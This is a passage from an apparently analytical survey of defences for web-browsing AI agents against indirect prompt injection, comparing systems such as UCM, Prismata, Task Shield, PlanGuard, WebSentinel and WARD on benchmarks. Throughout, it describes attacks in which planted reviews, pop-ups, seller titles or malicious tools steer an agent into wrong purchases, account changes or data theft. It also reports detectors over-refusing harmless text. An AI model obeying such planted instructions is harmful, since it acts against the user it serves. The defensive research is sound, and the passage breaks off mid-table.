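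By 2026, the original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so a defence could have scored zero without doing anything. Nikolić and colleagues strengthened the 12 GitLab attacks. They changed the user's task so that the agent had to read the attacked text, made the attacks less conspicuous, and had another model revise those that failed. They then ran them against Claude Sonnet 4:

| Defence | Attack success | Task success under attack |
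|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 97% |
| A warning in the agent's instructions | 8% | 100% |
| UCM | 0% | 100% |

With 12 attacks, 17% is about two successes, so the difference between no defence and a warning could be chance. UCM's zero is more informative, but mainly because the design predicts it. If the labels are correct, an attack that never enters the agent's context can't persuade the agent, however well written it is, so the experiment mostly confirms that the software works as described.

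Chow and colleagues also found that no attacks succeeded against UCM on WASP's 48 GitLab cases. None succeeded against their undefended agents on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, either, so the result can't show that masking helped. Another defence that replaces untrusted fields with variables also blocked every WASP attack in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026).

Low attack success rates for undefended agents may be misleading, because a model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would on a live website. In *WARP*, Li, Chew and colleagues asked six models to judge the purpose of runs from four benchmarks, including WASP. The models classified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as tests. UCM's guarantee for masked text doesn't rely on the agent's caution, so this problem affects it less than it affects a warning in the instructions.

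### Inferring labels from a page without its text

Most operators don't yet label their pages, so Nikolić and colleagues tested whether a language model could label them instead. The model would read any planted instructions while deciding what to mask, so an attacker could write them to trick the model into trusting them.

To avoid this, software first replaced each passage of text with a note of its length, replaced image descriptions and file names with generic markers, and removed the user-written parts of links. This left the page's structure, including its tags, class names and the nesting of its elements. A review might appear only as a marker for 79 characters of text inside an element with the class "review-body". That is often enough to identify reviews, because sites usually display them all through the same component.

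Claude Sonnet 4.5 received this skeleton, a short description of the site and examples of untrusted content. It proposed CSS selectors for the untrusted regions, and the researchers then asked it twice to look for anything it had missed. They compared the result with their own labels on three sites. Elements with the same tag and class name counted as one group, so a thousand comments with the same design counted once. The percentages below are shares of all groups that the model or the researchers marked as untrusted. F1 combines the share of untrusted groups the model found with the share of its choices that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

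| Site | Correctly masked | Masked unnecessarily | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 0.879 |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.997 |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | 0.840 |

The model was almost perfect on Reddit. Booking was harder because many of its class names are meaningless strings, so the model had to rely on a few readable tags and the overall layout. It missed about 7% of the untrusted groups on Booking and 10% on GitLab.

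Masking a harmless menu makes the agent's work harder but doesn't help an attacker, whereas missing an untrusted region exposes the agent to everything outsiders write there. The share of attacks that get through can exceed the 8.5% missed share, because attackers choose where to write and can use an unmasked field every time once they find it. A single such field removes the strict guarantee for that site, so a high F1 score is weak evidence of security.

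Nikolić and colleagues measured the effect of one such mistake by not masking GitLab's issue descriptions, which contain the WASP attacks. Attack success rose from 0% to 6%, compared with 8% for the warning alone and 17% for no defence. They suggest that the rate stayed low because UCM's instructions still included a warning that web content might be malicious. In their view, a single wrong label makes UCM only about as effective as a defence that depends on the model's judgement.

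Even that may be optimistic. With so few attacks, the differences between 6%, 8% and 17% are too small to rank the defences. The attacks were also not designed for an agent that believes the dangerous text has already been hidden. Such an agent might trust whatever remains visible, and an adaptive attacker could exploit that.

Inferred labels are therefore a reasonable way to reduce exposure on sites whose operators don't provide labels, but they don't give the same guarantee as correct labels. Nikolić and colleagues report no attack tests with inferred labels. Prismata also uses a model to decide which parts of a page to trust, which raises the same question of what happens when the model is wrong.

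### Picking the wrong item

Even if every label is correct, an attacker can make the quarantined model return a false answer of the right type. Nikolić and colleagues divide these data-flow attacks into attacks on totals or averages and attacks on single answers.

UCM sends each review to the quarantined model separately, with no memory of the others, so an instruction in one review can't alter how the model reads the next. An attacker would need to write a large share of a product's reviews to change the overall verdict, so a product with hundreds of reviews is much better protected than one with three.

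Single answers are easier to corrupt. A corrupted answer often just makes the agent fail or waste time, but it can do more damage when the agent has to choose one item from a list that outsiders wrote. Suppose the headphones are on a marketplace where other sellers write the product titles. The operator can't vouch for those titles, so UCM masks them. The agent might use the quarantined model to check whether each item is the one the user requested, and buy the first that gets a yes. If an attacker's listing causes the quarantined model to output yes, the agent buys the wrong product. Nikolić and colleagues call this selection hijacking.

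They looked for such weaknesses in the GitLab tasks by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 play an attacker who could set every answer from the quarantined model. Most of what it found would only stop the agent from finishing its task. Two findings affected security. In one, the agent worked on the wrong project, and in the other it gave the wrong person access to a project. Both attacks are harder to carry out than an ordinary injection because the attacker must guess the user's task beforehand and have an item of their own among those the agent checks. Even so, when Zverev and colleagues later tested UCM on six scenarios with false data, 43.3% to 63.3% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

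Nikolić and colleagues propose asking about all the candidates at once. If the user wants one particular item and two candidates get a yes, the software can treat the duplicate as a sign of tampering and stop. This works only if the real item is among the candidates, and it wouldn't help with a request such as the most comfortable pair, where several items could qualify. They also suggest rules for sensitive actions, such as having the user confirm a purchase or a new project member. They tested neither measure. A confirmation would help only if it showed the user the real name of the product or person, which UCM hides from the agent.

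## Limiting what the agent sees and clicks with Prismata

UCM needs someone to label a site before the agent visits it, and most sites have no labels. Labels also don't show which of the shop's own buttons a task requires. Prismata, which Villa and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley published in July 2026, works out the labels and the required buttons while the agent is running, without help from the site operator. It removes content that the task doesn't need and stops the agent from using unneeded controls.

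A program has to read the page to tell whether a button buys headphones or changes a delivery address, but the page also contains the attacker's review. If a model reads the whole page to set the agent's permissions, the review could cause it to classify the address form as part of the checkout.

Villa and colleagues call the attack cross-site prompt injection, after cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code into a page that other people open. Sites prevent cross-site scripting by removing code from what visitors submit. They can't remove instructions to a language model in the same way, because any ordinary sentence might be an instruction. Zverev and colleagues conclude that only the site operator can supply reliable labels for individual elements. Prismata has a model supply the labels instead, but tightly restricts what the model reads before it labels them.

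### Permissions for one task

Prismata follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access its job requires. It applies this to each task separately. For example, the agent might be able to use an account-settings link when the user asks to set a new delivery address, but not when the user asks for headphones.

A policy model first decides which content to keep according to who supplied it, such as the site's developers, its users or outside companies like advertisers. It reads the user's request but nothing from the page, so an attacker who writes on the page can't influence this decision. For a simple purchase, it could discard the reviews and advertisements. If the user wants headphones that reviewers find comfortable, the reviews have to stay, but the agent only needs to read them.

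Two more steps then set permissions for individual controls. Each element ends up hidden from the agent, visible but read-only, or available to click and fill in.

### The path to a button

The Buy button's critical path is the chain of nested elements from the root of the DOM tree to the button. On the shop page, the path starts at the root, which is the whole document, and goes through the main area, the product panel and the purchase form to the button. The reviews are on another branch, so they are not on the path, even if they appear right beside the button on the screen.

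For each control, a second model called the action gate receives the user's task and the control's critical path, and nothing else from the page. It decides whether the task calls for that control. For an element e, Villa and colleagues write this as:

cap_gate(e) = ActionGate(path(e), task)

Here "cap" stands for capability, the permission that the gate grants. If the attacker's text is not on the path, the gate receives the same input as it would without the attack, so the text can't affect the decision, however persuasive it is.

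The gate can still be wrong about what a control does, but the attacker can't cause that mistake. On the shop page, the gate should allow the Buy button and refuse the account-settings link, whose path runs through the site's header. If the agent reads the planted review and tries to open the settings, the software rejects the click.

The model would probably judge an element's purpose more accurately if it could also read what was inside and around the element. Villa and colleagues accept some loss of accuracy to keep the attacker's text out.

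### Labels that can only lose privilege

The gate alone can't handle every control, because some controls are inside content that outsiders wrote. If a review contains a link, the link's critical path passes through the review, so the gate receives any attacker text on that path.

For these controls, Prismata adapts the Biba integrity model, which Kenneth Biba developed in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Biba wanted to stop unreliable data from corrupting reliable programs and files, whereas earlier military computer security had mostly focused on keeping secrets from leaking. He gave each program and file an integrity level. Under his strict policy, a program can't read data below its own level or modify data above it.

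Another version, the low-water mark policy, lets a program read anything but lowers its level to match the least reliable thing it has read. If program s has integrity level il(s) and reads file o, its new level is:

il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

A program's level can fall but never rise. Since a program can modify only files at or below its own level, one that has read unreliable data can no longer alter anything more reliable than that data.

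Prismata's version, called Biba parsing, applies a similar rule to the DOM. It starts at the root and moves down the critical path one element at a time. At each step, a labelling model receives only the current element and its ancestors. The model chooses from fixed options to label who supplied the element and what the agent may do with it. The software locks these labels before it reveals the next element.

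Once the model finds a sign that outsiders' content is about to begin, such as a container named "reviews", the software gives everything inside that container the same low label without querying the model again. The text of a review can't raise its label, because the software fixes the label before any labeling model reads the review.

Each control then receives the lower of its two permissions:

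cap(e) = min(cap_gate(e), cap_biba(e))

The gate checks whether the task calls for the control, and Biba parsing checks whether the control is inside content that outsiders supplied. An attacker has to defeat both to make a forbidden control usable.

MITRE noted that the low-water mark policy had "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program could lose access to files it needed and would have to restart to recover. Prismata could cause a similar problem. If a shop puts its own "report this review" button inside the review's container, the button inherits the low label, and the agent may be unable to press it when the user asks it to report a fake review.

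Ordinary software enforces the permissions. It removes hidden content from the page description that the agent receives, and it checks each action before the browser carries it out. This is possible because the agent can use only a fixed set of commands, none of which runs arbitrary code. Commands to click or enter text always specify an element, so the software can look up that element's permission. The permissions don't restrict the few commands that specify no element, such as waiting or ending the task.

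### Three places for the attacker's text

Villa and colleagues distinguish three cases, according to where the attacker's text is in relation to a control.

In Case 1, the planted review is on its own branch of the tree, off the critical path of the Buy button and the account-settings link. Neither the gate nor the labelling model receives it when deciding about those controls, so the review can't influence their permissions.

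In Case 2, the text is on the path, but something above it shows that the content below comes from outsiders. Suppose the review contains a link to a fake checkout page. The gate might mistakenly accept the link as part of the purchase. But the path to the link passes through the "reviews" container, and Biba parsing has already fixed a low label for everything inside. The lower permission applies, so the agent can't use the link.

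In case 3, the exposed one, the text is on the path and nothing above it gives a warning. Suppose the shop is a marketplace that puts each listing, including its Buy button, in a box described only by the seller's product name. If the site's class names are meaningless strings, neither model has any sign that an outsider wrote the description. Both models read the seller's text before deciding about the button, so a malicious seller could influence both.

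Even in Case 3, the models may decide correctly, and the attacker can affect only controls whose paths pass through the planted text. The account-settings link would keep its correct permission because its path doesn't pass through the seller's listing.

### Where outsiders' text appears on real pages

To find out how common Case 3 is, Villa and colleagues surveyed 5,664 pages. Half came from the web archive Common Crawl, one from each of 2,832 popular domains. The other half came from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded browsing tasks on real websites. One language model identified the content that outsiders had supplied. A second searched the path to each piece for the first structural sign that untrusted content was coming.

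| | Number | Share of untrusted content |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of untrusted content | 90,408 | 100% |
| On the critical path to a control | 1,086 | 1.2% |
| On such a path, with no warning sign above | 94 | 0.10% |
| As above, excluding links | 15 | 0.017% |

Almost 99% of the untrusted content had no control inside it, so it fell under Case 1. Most of the rest had a warning sign above it. Villa and colleagues suggest that ordinary web design produces these signs. Developers often name containers after what they hold, and accessibility standards call for headings before the content they describe. Search engines also rank clearly structured pages higher.

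Of the 94 pieces that neither mechanism covers, 79 involved links. Villa and colleagues treat these as low-risk because following a link within a well-built site doesn't change anything, and links to other sites are outside their definition of the attack. The second reason is hard to reconcile with their own experiments, in which an attack succeeds if the agent clicks something meant to take it to a malicious website. For that kind of attack, 94 is the more relevant figure.

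The percentages may also understate an attacker's opportunities. A page with a thousand safe reviews adds a thousand to the total, while a badly built seller's box adds only one, and the attacker can choose that box. Counting by page is still reassuring, because the 94 pieces can have appeared on at most 94 of the 5,664 pages, or 1.7%. The share of websites with a Case 3 control on any page could be higher, since the archive sample includes only one page from each domain.

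The survey relies on language models, although the researchers refined the first model's instructions against pages they had checked by hand. The second model also had an easier task than Prismata's labeller, because it searched for a warning sign above content already marked as untrusted. The labeller has to detect the sign without information about what follows. The survey may therefore have counted some signs that are not obvious enough for the labeller to act on.

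### Tests with malicious pop-ups

Villa and colleagues tested Prismata on WebArena, whose tasks run on working copies of a shop, a forum, GitLab and other sites. The agent used GPT-5.4 mini and worked mainly from the accessibility tree. The attacks were pop-ups that resembled advertisements and were meant to make the agent click through to a malicious website. Some offered a shortcut, some falsely said the task was complete, and some tried to override the user's instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content at all, even with a single click.

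The table shows averages over three runs:

| Type of pop-up | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | Task success without Prismata | Task success with Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| False completion | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Overriding instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| Average of the three attacks | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |

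Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7% and raised task success under attack from 4.5% to 23.0%. Without pop-ups, it reduced task success by 3.3 percentage points.

Villa and colleagues also found that Prismata itself removed the attack or made it read-only 93.1% of the time on average. Some of the remaining attacks failed because the agent ignored them. The 0.7% therefore depends partly on the agent's behaviour, and a different agent might click more of the pop-ups that Prismata misses.

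The pop-ups mainly test whether Prismata can block a control that an outsider has added. They are less informative about attacks that misuse the site's own controls, such as the review that sends the agent to change the delivery address. For those, Villa and colleagues used the attacks from WASP, one of which tries to change the email address on the user's account. Only the email attack succeeded without Prismata, out of 42 attacks, and none succeeded with it. The action gate should stop the email attack, but a drop from one success to zero is very little evidence.

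Villa and colleagues then ran adaptive versions of the three pop-up attacks on a set of 20 tasks. Without Prismata, the success rates were 100% for shortcuts, 65% for false completion and 85% for overriding instructions. With Prismata, all three fell to zero, though zero successes in 20 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. They don't break down the results by case, so we can't tell how Prismata performs in Case 3, where an attacker who understood the design would try to place the text.

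### What a 30% baseline can show

The undefended agent completed only 29.9% of its tasks, which is low for 2026. The model is only part of the reason. When Villa and colleagues tried the larger GPT-5.4 in the same basic agent software, it reached 33.6% on the full benchmark. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports 71.2% for the older GPT-5 and 71.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, both with more elaborate software around the model.

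*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a much higher score, an average of 55.12% for undefended agents using three frontier models on 400 WebArena tasks. The tasks and agents differed, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they show that Villa and colleagues tested Prismata on a fairly weak agent.

This makes it harder to judge how much the defence reduces performance. A loss of 3.3 points is about 11% of the tasks the agent could otherwise complete. An agent with a 70% success rate would drop by nearly 8 points if it lost the same proportion.

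A stronger agent might lose more than that, because the extra tasks it can complete are probably longer, and one wrongly blocked control can ruin a whole task. If 1% of steps needed a control that Prismata had wrongly blocked, and the agent couldn't find another way, a 10-step task would fail about 10% of the time and a 40-step task about 33%. But a stronger agent may also be better at finding another way, so it could instead lose less.

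Villa and colleagues built a replay test that takes runs completed by an undefended agent and checks whether Prismata would have blocked any of the steps. Running it on the successful tasks of an agent with a 70% success rate could help show how often Prismata interferes with longer work, although it would miss cases where the agent could have taken a different route.

The drop from 85.5% to 0.7% may overstate how much protection Prismata would add to a stronger model. These pop-ups easily fooled GPT-5.4 mini, a weak agent, but such a model might resist many of them, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every WASP attack in Chow and colleagues' tests. The low rate with Prismata is more likely to carry over to other models, because the software rejects forbidden clicks regardless of the model.

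With Prismata, the agent completed 26.6% of tasks when there were no pop-ups and 23.0% when there were. It kept about 86% of its usual success rate under attack, while the undefended agent kept only 15% of its own.

### Labels checked by hand

Since the permissions depend on a model's labels, Villa and colleagues compared those labels with a human expert's. The expert labelled 20 page captures, four from each of five WebArena sites, spending about an hour on each capture. The researchers then applied the same policy to both sets of labels and compared which elements remained available to the agent.

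The Prismata paper tests six models as labellers by comparing their labels with an expert's. Precision is the share of elements allowed under the model's labels that the expert's labels also allow. Low precision weakens security because the model's labels let through elements that the expert's would have kept out. Recall is the share of elements allowed under the expert's labels that the model's labels also allow. Low recall makes the agent less useful but doesn't help an attacker.

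All six models had a precision above 93%. GPT-5.4 nano had the highest precision, at 98.7%, and the lowest recall, at 82.7%. It made few dangerous mistakes but withheld about a sixth of what the agent should have had. Gemini 3 Flash had the best balance of precision and recall, with an F1 score of 95.1%.

At 98.7% precision, if a page had 300 elements available to the agent, the expert's labels would have excluded about four of them. Most such mistakes probably wouldn't matter, but one involving a sensitive button could. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that an average over many elements doesn't show the worst case.

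The captures contained no attacks, so this comparison measures the model's ordinary mistakes, not its resistance to manipulation. Manipulation would matter mostly in Case 3, because the design keeps the attacker's text away from the decisive label in the other two cases. Only one expert labelled each page, and Villa and colleagues note that fatigue may have caused some errors in the expert labels.

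Nikolić and colleagues tested text-free labelling, which excludes both the attacker's words and any trusted wording that would help. Prismata's labeller can use trusted wording higher up the path, but in Case 3 it also reads the attacker's words.

### Time and cost

Prismata calls models far more often than an undefended agent, because it may have to assess every control on a page. On 20 tasks, the undefended agent's model calls took about 1,650 seconds. With Prismata, the agent's calls took about 1,780 seconds, and the policy model, action gate and labeller added another 2,350, making the total 2.5 times as long. The user's wait may not grow by that much, since Prismata can run many of its calls at the same time.

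The cost rose by less, from an estimated $1.11 to $1.62 for all 20 tasks, or from about 5.5 to 8 cents per task, partly because Prismata uses cheap models and reuses their answers. Product pages on the same site usually share a layout, so a decision about the header on one page can often apply to the next. Reuse saved $2.92 across the tasks, so a user who visited many unfamiliar sites would probably pay more per task than one who returned to the same shop.

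### Attacks that stay within the permissions

Prismata works with text, and Villa and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't stop attacks hidden in images or sound. They tested it with agents that read the accessibility tree. An agent that works from screenshots could still receive a malicious image in content that Prismata left visible. Prismata also labels a captured copy of the page, and the live page may change before the agent clicks.

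More fundamentally, Prismata can't stop an attack that needs only the permissions the user's task requires, such as the fake review that sways a purchase. An agent looking for the most comfortable headphones has to read the reviews and be able to buy any suitable pair, so Prismata would allow every step. Choudhary and colleagues object more generally that any visible read-only text can steer the agent towards any control it is allowed to use.

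The protection Prismata gives therefore depends on the task. If the user names the exact headphones, the policy can remove the reviews and the gate can block most other controls. But an agent asked to answer customers' messages has to read outsiders' text and act on it, so Prismata can restrict very little. For tasks that need outsiders' content with full permissions, Villa and colleagues suggest handing the risky part to a separate quarantined web agent, but they leave this to future work.

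## Checking text and actions against the user's request

UCM and Prismata depend on knowing which parts of a page outsiders wrote. Other defences reject any text or action that wouldn't help with the user's request, whoever wrote the text. Prismata's action gate similarly compares each control on a page with the request, and Guo and colleagues suggested this kind of check for phones after their visual filter failed.

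A check on incoming text compares a page or a tool's output with the user's request before the agent acts on it. This can stop an attack before it affects any later step, but the checker has to read the attacker's words. A check on actions compares each command with the request before the software carries it out. It can work from the request and the command alone, so it doesn't have to read the attacker's text. But a short command, such as a click on element "e12", reveals little about its effect.

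### Task Shield

In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025) check both text and actions against the user's request. They argue that a defence should look for text that doesn't serve the user, instead of text that seems harmful. In one of their examples, a user wants the preparation steps for one dish on a menu, but the menu's footer contains an instruction to cover every other dish as well. The footer doesn't look malicious, but an agent that obeys it lets a stranger decide what it does and how much processing the user pays for.

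Under their rule, an instruction passes if it helps to achieve at least one thing the user asked for, given the conversation so far. A language model applies the rule in two steps. It first extracts every instruction from a message, including any buried inside other text. It then scores each instruction e from 0 to 1 against each of the user's tasks t, and the software adds up the scores:

S(e) = Σ s(e, t), summed over the user's tasks

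The software treats the instruction as misaligned only if S(e) is zero. Jia and colleagues first tried a yes-or-no judgment, but the model sometimes rejected legitimate preparation, such as checking which meeting rooms are free before booking one. The low threshold fixes this problem, but it also helps an attacker, who only needs to make an instruction look slightly useful.

If the agent proposes a misaligned tool call, the software blocks it and reminds the agent of the user's tasks. If a tool's output contains a misaligned instruction, the agent still receives the whole output, with a warning attached. The planted text can therefore still influence the agent, so the action check has to catch any misaligned tool call that results. On the shop page, Task Shield should flag the instruction in the review, and should block the address change if the agent attempts it anyway.

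Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo, whose tasks cover banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. With GPT-4o as both agent and checker, Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest of three fixed attack types from 47.7% to 2.1%. Task success under attack rose from 50.1% to 69.8%. Without attacks, it rose from 69.1% to 73.2%, a difference of four tasks out of 97. On GPT-4o mini, attack success fell from 27.2% to 2.2%.

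They also ran the two checks separately on the Slack tasks, with GPT-4o mini:

| Version | Attack success | Task success under attack | Median time per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 57.1% | 48.6% | 6 seconds |
| Actions only | 7.6% | 52.4% | 39 seconds |
| Incoming text only | 4.8% | 63.8% | 19 seconds |
| Both | 1.0% | 50.5% | 63 seconds |

Jia and colleagues conclude that checking incoming text is the better choice when resources are limited. The timing results support this, but the security figures are too close to decide it. Of the 105 attack cases in the Slack set, the three defended versions let through eight, five and one. The text check alone improved task success, but the full version lost most of that gain, and a quarter of its conversations took longer than three minutes.

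A later test by other researchers found a much larger drop in task success. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, ran Task Shield on AgentDojo with the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash as both agent and checker. Attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% without a defence, but task success without attacks fell by about half, from 88.7% to 43.3%. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, which may explain part of the larger drop. The choice of checking model may also matter a great deal, since the scores depend on it and a model that gives zeros more readily will block more legitimate work.

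### A plan written before the agent reads anything

Task Shield's checker reads text that the attacker may have written. Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, keep that text away from the part of their system that sets the standard. Before the agent starts, a separate model called the isolated planner receives the user's instruction and the list of available tools, and nothing else. It writes a reference set of the actions it expects, each consisting of a tool and its parameters:

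S_ref = P(I, T)

Here P is the planner, I is the user's instruction and T is the list of tools. The inputs don't include any emails or web pages, so an attacker can't change the result.

Ordinary software then checks each action the agent proposes against this set. An exact match passes. If the tool is not in the set, the software blocks the action. If the tool is in the set but the parameters differ, a second model decides whether the difference is harmless. Parameters often differ because the planner might write a date as "last_week" and the agent might write "lastweek".

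If the shop offered separate tools for searching, ordering and editing the account, the planner would list only the search and order tools for a headphones purchase. The software would then block the planted address change without any model judging it.

Gong and Deng tested only agents with dedicated tools, and an ordinary web page would be much harder. A browser agent has only a few commands, such as click and type, and almost every plan would include them. The planner hasn't seen the page, so it couldn't name the elements to click. Nearly every action would then use a planned command with parameters that weren't in the plan, and the second model would have to decide.

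Their test used InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attack cases that aim either to cause direct harm, such as transferring money, or to steal data. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent's model and told the agent to carry out any command it found in a tool's output, so that the model's own resistance to attacks wouldn't hide the defence's effect. The full defence cut the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero. Exact matching alone also reached zero, but it wrongly blocked harmless activity 27.0% of the time in the direct-harm half of the benchmark and 38.0% in the data-theft half. Adding the second model cut those rates to 1.0% and 3.3%.

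The result of zero is due largely to the kind of attack InjecAgent uses. Its user requests need 17 tools, while its attacks try to make the agent use tools from a separate list of 62. An attack therefore usually calls for a tool that the planner had no reason to include, and simple matching blocks it. The benchmark does little to test the second model's harder job, which is to catch attacks that use the right tool with the wrong values, such as a payment to the wrong account.

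The attacker's text can also influence the second model through the reasoning that the agent wrote before acting, which the second model receives along with the instruction, the reference set and the proposed action. The agent wrote this reasoning after reading the planted text, so a hijacked agent may well give a convincing reason for the new account number. Gong and Deng themselves criticise an earlier defence on these grounds, arguing that once an injection has taken over a model, it has probably corrupted the model's reasoning too.

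They didn't test adaptive attacks, but they argue that an attacker would have to make the agent copy a complicated injection into a parameter, and that fields such as dates and amounts would reject it as badly formatted. That is reasonable for a date, but the body of an email accepts any text, and their argument doesn't address the agent's reasoning. Withholding the reasoning from the second model would block attacks through it, but might cause more false alarms.

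### Chrome's critic and its list of sites

In December 2025, while previewing agent features in Chrome, Google published a design for checking agents' actions in the browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls indirect prompt injection the primary new threat to agentic browsers and names user reviews as one place it can appear. According to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*, the central component is the User Alignment Critic, a second model based on Gemini. It is isolated from untrusted web content and checks whether each proposed action fits the user's goal.

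Chrome also restricts which sites the agent can use for a given task, letting it read from some and click or type only on others. Google says in TechCrunch's *Google details security measures for Chrome's agentic features* that data from the readable sites "can only be passed on to the writable origins". An origin is roughly the part of a web address that identifies the site. The browser can enforce some of this without relying on a model's judgement, by not sending the model anything from sites outside the readable set.

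The two measures cover different attacks. If text in a review led the agent to try sending the user's card details to an attacker's website, the site limits should stop it, because buying headphones doesn't involve that website. The critic would have to catch the change of delivery address. The site limits wouldn't stop it, because the review, the Buy button and the account settings are all on the shop's site, which the agent must be able to read and write to complete the purchase.

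How well the critic could judge an action depends on what information it receives about it. A critic that receives only a click command has little to judge. Adding the button's name would help, but on a marketplace the seller may have written that name. Adding the agent's explanation would create the same weakness as in PlanGuard's second stage. Isolating the critic helps only if the description of each action comes from a source the attacker can't write to.

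Besides the critic, Chrome uses a detector that looks for injections while the planning model works, and it requires the user to confirm sensitive actions such as payments, according to daily.dev's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* describes the aim as making attacks difficult and costly, a more modest goal than UCM's guarantee.

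### Finding the passage that doesn't belong

A check on incoming text can be more useful if it identifies the suspect passage, because the software can then remove that passage and keep the rest of the page. *WebSentinel* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing each passage with the purpose of its page, not with the user's request. For example, a pop-up that orders the reader to abandon their task is out of place on a news article, whatever the user asked for.

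WebSentinel first collects the parts of a page where earlier attacks have placed their text, such as comments, messages, forms and pop-ups. Software finds most of them by matching patterns in the page's code. Pop-ups vary too much for this method, which found only 1% of them in one test, so a language model looks for them instead. A second model then examines each part alongside a shortened version of the page. It checks whether the part duplicates something already there, misleads or pressures the reader, or collects sensitive data without good reason.

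Wang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on 3,698 pages containing attacks and 1,252 clean ones. It classified 99.1% of them correctly, compared with 87.1% for the best existing detector. For every type of page, it missed at most 1.2% of attacks and flagged at most 1.4% of clean pages.

The model needed to see the surrounding page to judge each part reliably. One set of attacks adds or copies form elements to collect personal data. When the model saw each part without its page, its miss rate on these attacks rose from 1.2% to 49.7%, and its false alarm rate on the matching clean pages rose from 1.3% to 54.8%. A second delivery form, for example, looks normal to a model that can't see that the page already has one.

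But WebSentinel still depends partly on knowing where outsiders can write. Its patterns for comments include the class names that Reddit and GitLab use, so a site built differently would need new patterns. It also has no category for text such as a marketplace seller's product title, and it can't judge text it doesn't extract. In a small adaptive test, an automated attacker had 20 rounds to improve its text. The share of attacks that WebSentinel missed rose only from 0.7% to 2.0%, and attack success fell from 64% without the defence to 6% with it. Wang and colleagues think that evading the checks forced the attacker to write less harmful text, and they list stronger adaptive attacks as future work.

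*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a small guard model instead of prompting a large one. The guard receives the user's instruction, the page's code and a screenshot, and classifies the page as malicious or benign. It also indicates whether the injection is in the code, the screenshot or both. Because it receives the screenshot, it can catch text that exists only in an image, which WebSentinel can't. The guard is small enough to finish while the agent is still choosing its next action, so it adds no delay.

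The guard's training data consist of about 177,000 examples, roughly half of them harmless. Cao and colleagues then added examples in which the planted text addresses the guard itself. Before this extra training, such text could, in the worst cases, cut the share of attacks caught to 35% for the smaller model and 17% for the larger one. Afterwards, both models caught every attack in that test. Finally, the researchers used an automated attacker to search for text that the guard missed, and trained the guard on that text.

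WARD caught every attack on four outside benchmarks, including WASP. It falsely flagged 0.26% of 7,605 agent steps on ordinary WebArena tasks. Those tasks averaged about 9.5 steps, so around 2% of them would contain a false alarm if the errors were independent. At WebSentinel's worst rate of 1.4%, about 12% would. The two systems have not been tested on the same pages, so this comparison shows only how a small difference in the false alarm rate per page can add up over a whole task.

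WARD stops most adaptive attacks, but not all. When the attacker used in training got ten attempts at each new example, it succeeded on 3% to 6% of them. A different attack system, aimed at text tasks such as summarising and answering questions, succeeded about 3% of the time, compared with 92% against an untrained detector called PromptArmor. A 3% rate would still be a problem on a popular site, where one malicious review might reach thousands of agents.

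### When a detector learns what attacks look like

A trained guard may learn features that are common in its attack examples without learning what makes them attacks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested for this by running defences on harmless text. They examined two methods that retrain the model, StruQ and SecAlign, and five separate detectors.

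In one experiment, each prompt contained two ordinary exam questions. Llama 3 retrained with StruQ refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second, while the unmodified model refused 0.5% and 4%. The retrained model had apparently learned to treat later text as an attack, because attacks in the training data tend to come after the legitimate text.

Li and colleagues also tested 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. The detector ProtectAIv2 rejected 53.9% of them, compared with 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts, and LakeraGuard rejected 58.5% compared with 9.1%. The two sets of prompts also differ in other ways, so removing only the suspicious words is a better measure of their effect. This lowered rejections by 30 percentage points for ProtectAIv2 and 11 for LakeraGuard. The words barely affected some defences, and Mistral retrained with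 SecAlign rejected none of the 113 prompts.

For a web agent, mistakes like these would occur on ordinary pages full of instructions, such as recipes, help articles and checkout forms. Li and colleagues did not test Task Shield, PlanGuard or WARD. The first two prompt general-purpose models and have no attack examples to overfit, although those models may have their own biases. The criticism applies more to WARD, but its designers took a precaution that Li and colleagues recommend. Many of its harmless examples place innocent text in the same pop-ups, banners and comments that the attacks use, so WARD can't identify attacks by location alone. Its low false-alarm rate on WebArena suggests that this worked, at least on those sites.

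### Labels, stripping and judgement on the same attacks

Studies of these defences usually differ in their models, tasks and attacks, so it is hard to tell which kind of check produced a good result. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on the same attacks. In its tests, a page offers tools through WebMCP, and the attacker controls a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising or analytics script. The browser gives this script the same privileges as the site's own code, so it can register a malicious tool next to the site's real ones.

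The attacker could plant instructions in the tool's description, which the agent reads when choosing a tool, or in the content that a tool returns. Lee and colleagues ran each combination 80 times and counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and the attacker received the data:

| Defence | Successes with planted description | Successes with planted returned content |
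|---|---|---|
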